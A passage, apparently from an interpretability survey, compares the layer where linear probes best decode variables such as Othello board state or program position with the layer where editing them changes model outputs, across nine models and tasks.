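| Position after a program | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 28 | Layer 20 (table) or about 16 (text) | Layers 14 to 18 |
| Othello board | Othello-GPT, 8 | Layer 7 | Layers 4 to 8 together |
| Release date | Llama-2-7B, 32 | Plateau from about halfway | Not compared; neuron in layer 19 |
| Location of a city | GPT-Neo, 24 | Plateau from about layer 12 | Not compared; only layer 12 tested |
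| Relation word | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 28 | Layers 8, 16 and 24 equally | Not reported by layer |
| Partner's expertise | Llama-3.3-70B, 80 | Layer 8 | Layer 40 onwards |
| Number of objects | Vision transformers | Final layers | Middle layers |
| Capital of a country | Instruction-tuned Llama | Layer 30 onwards | Around layer 5 |
| Navigation or logic problem | Chameleon-7B, 32 | All layers equally | Layer 5 |

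The layer where the probe works best and the layer where the model uses the information don't clearly coincide in any of the nine cases. Among the five spatial cases, only program execution and Othello allow a comparison. In program execution, the two layers match if the probe's peak is at layer 16, and are close but don't match if it is at layer 20. In Othello, the best edits started three layers before the probe's peak but also included the peak layer.

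When a model has to compute a variable and then use it, it makes sense that editing the variable is effective shortly before the probe's peak, where the position is clear enough to edit and enough layers remain to turn it into an answer. The closest match is at layer 8 of the random-walk model, where the coordinate probe's peak coincided with the result of removing past directions, although that experiment did not change the coordinates themselves.
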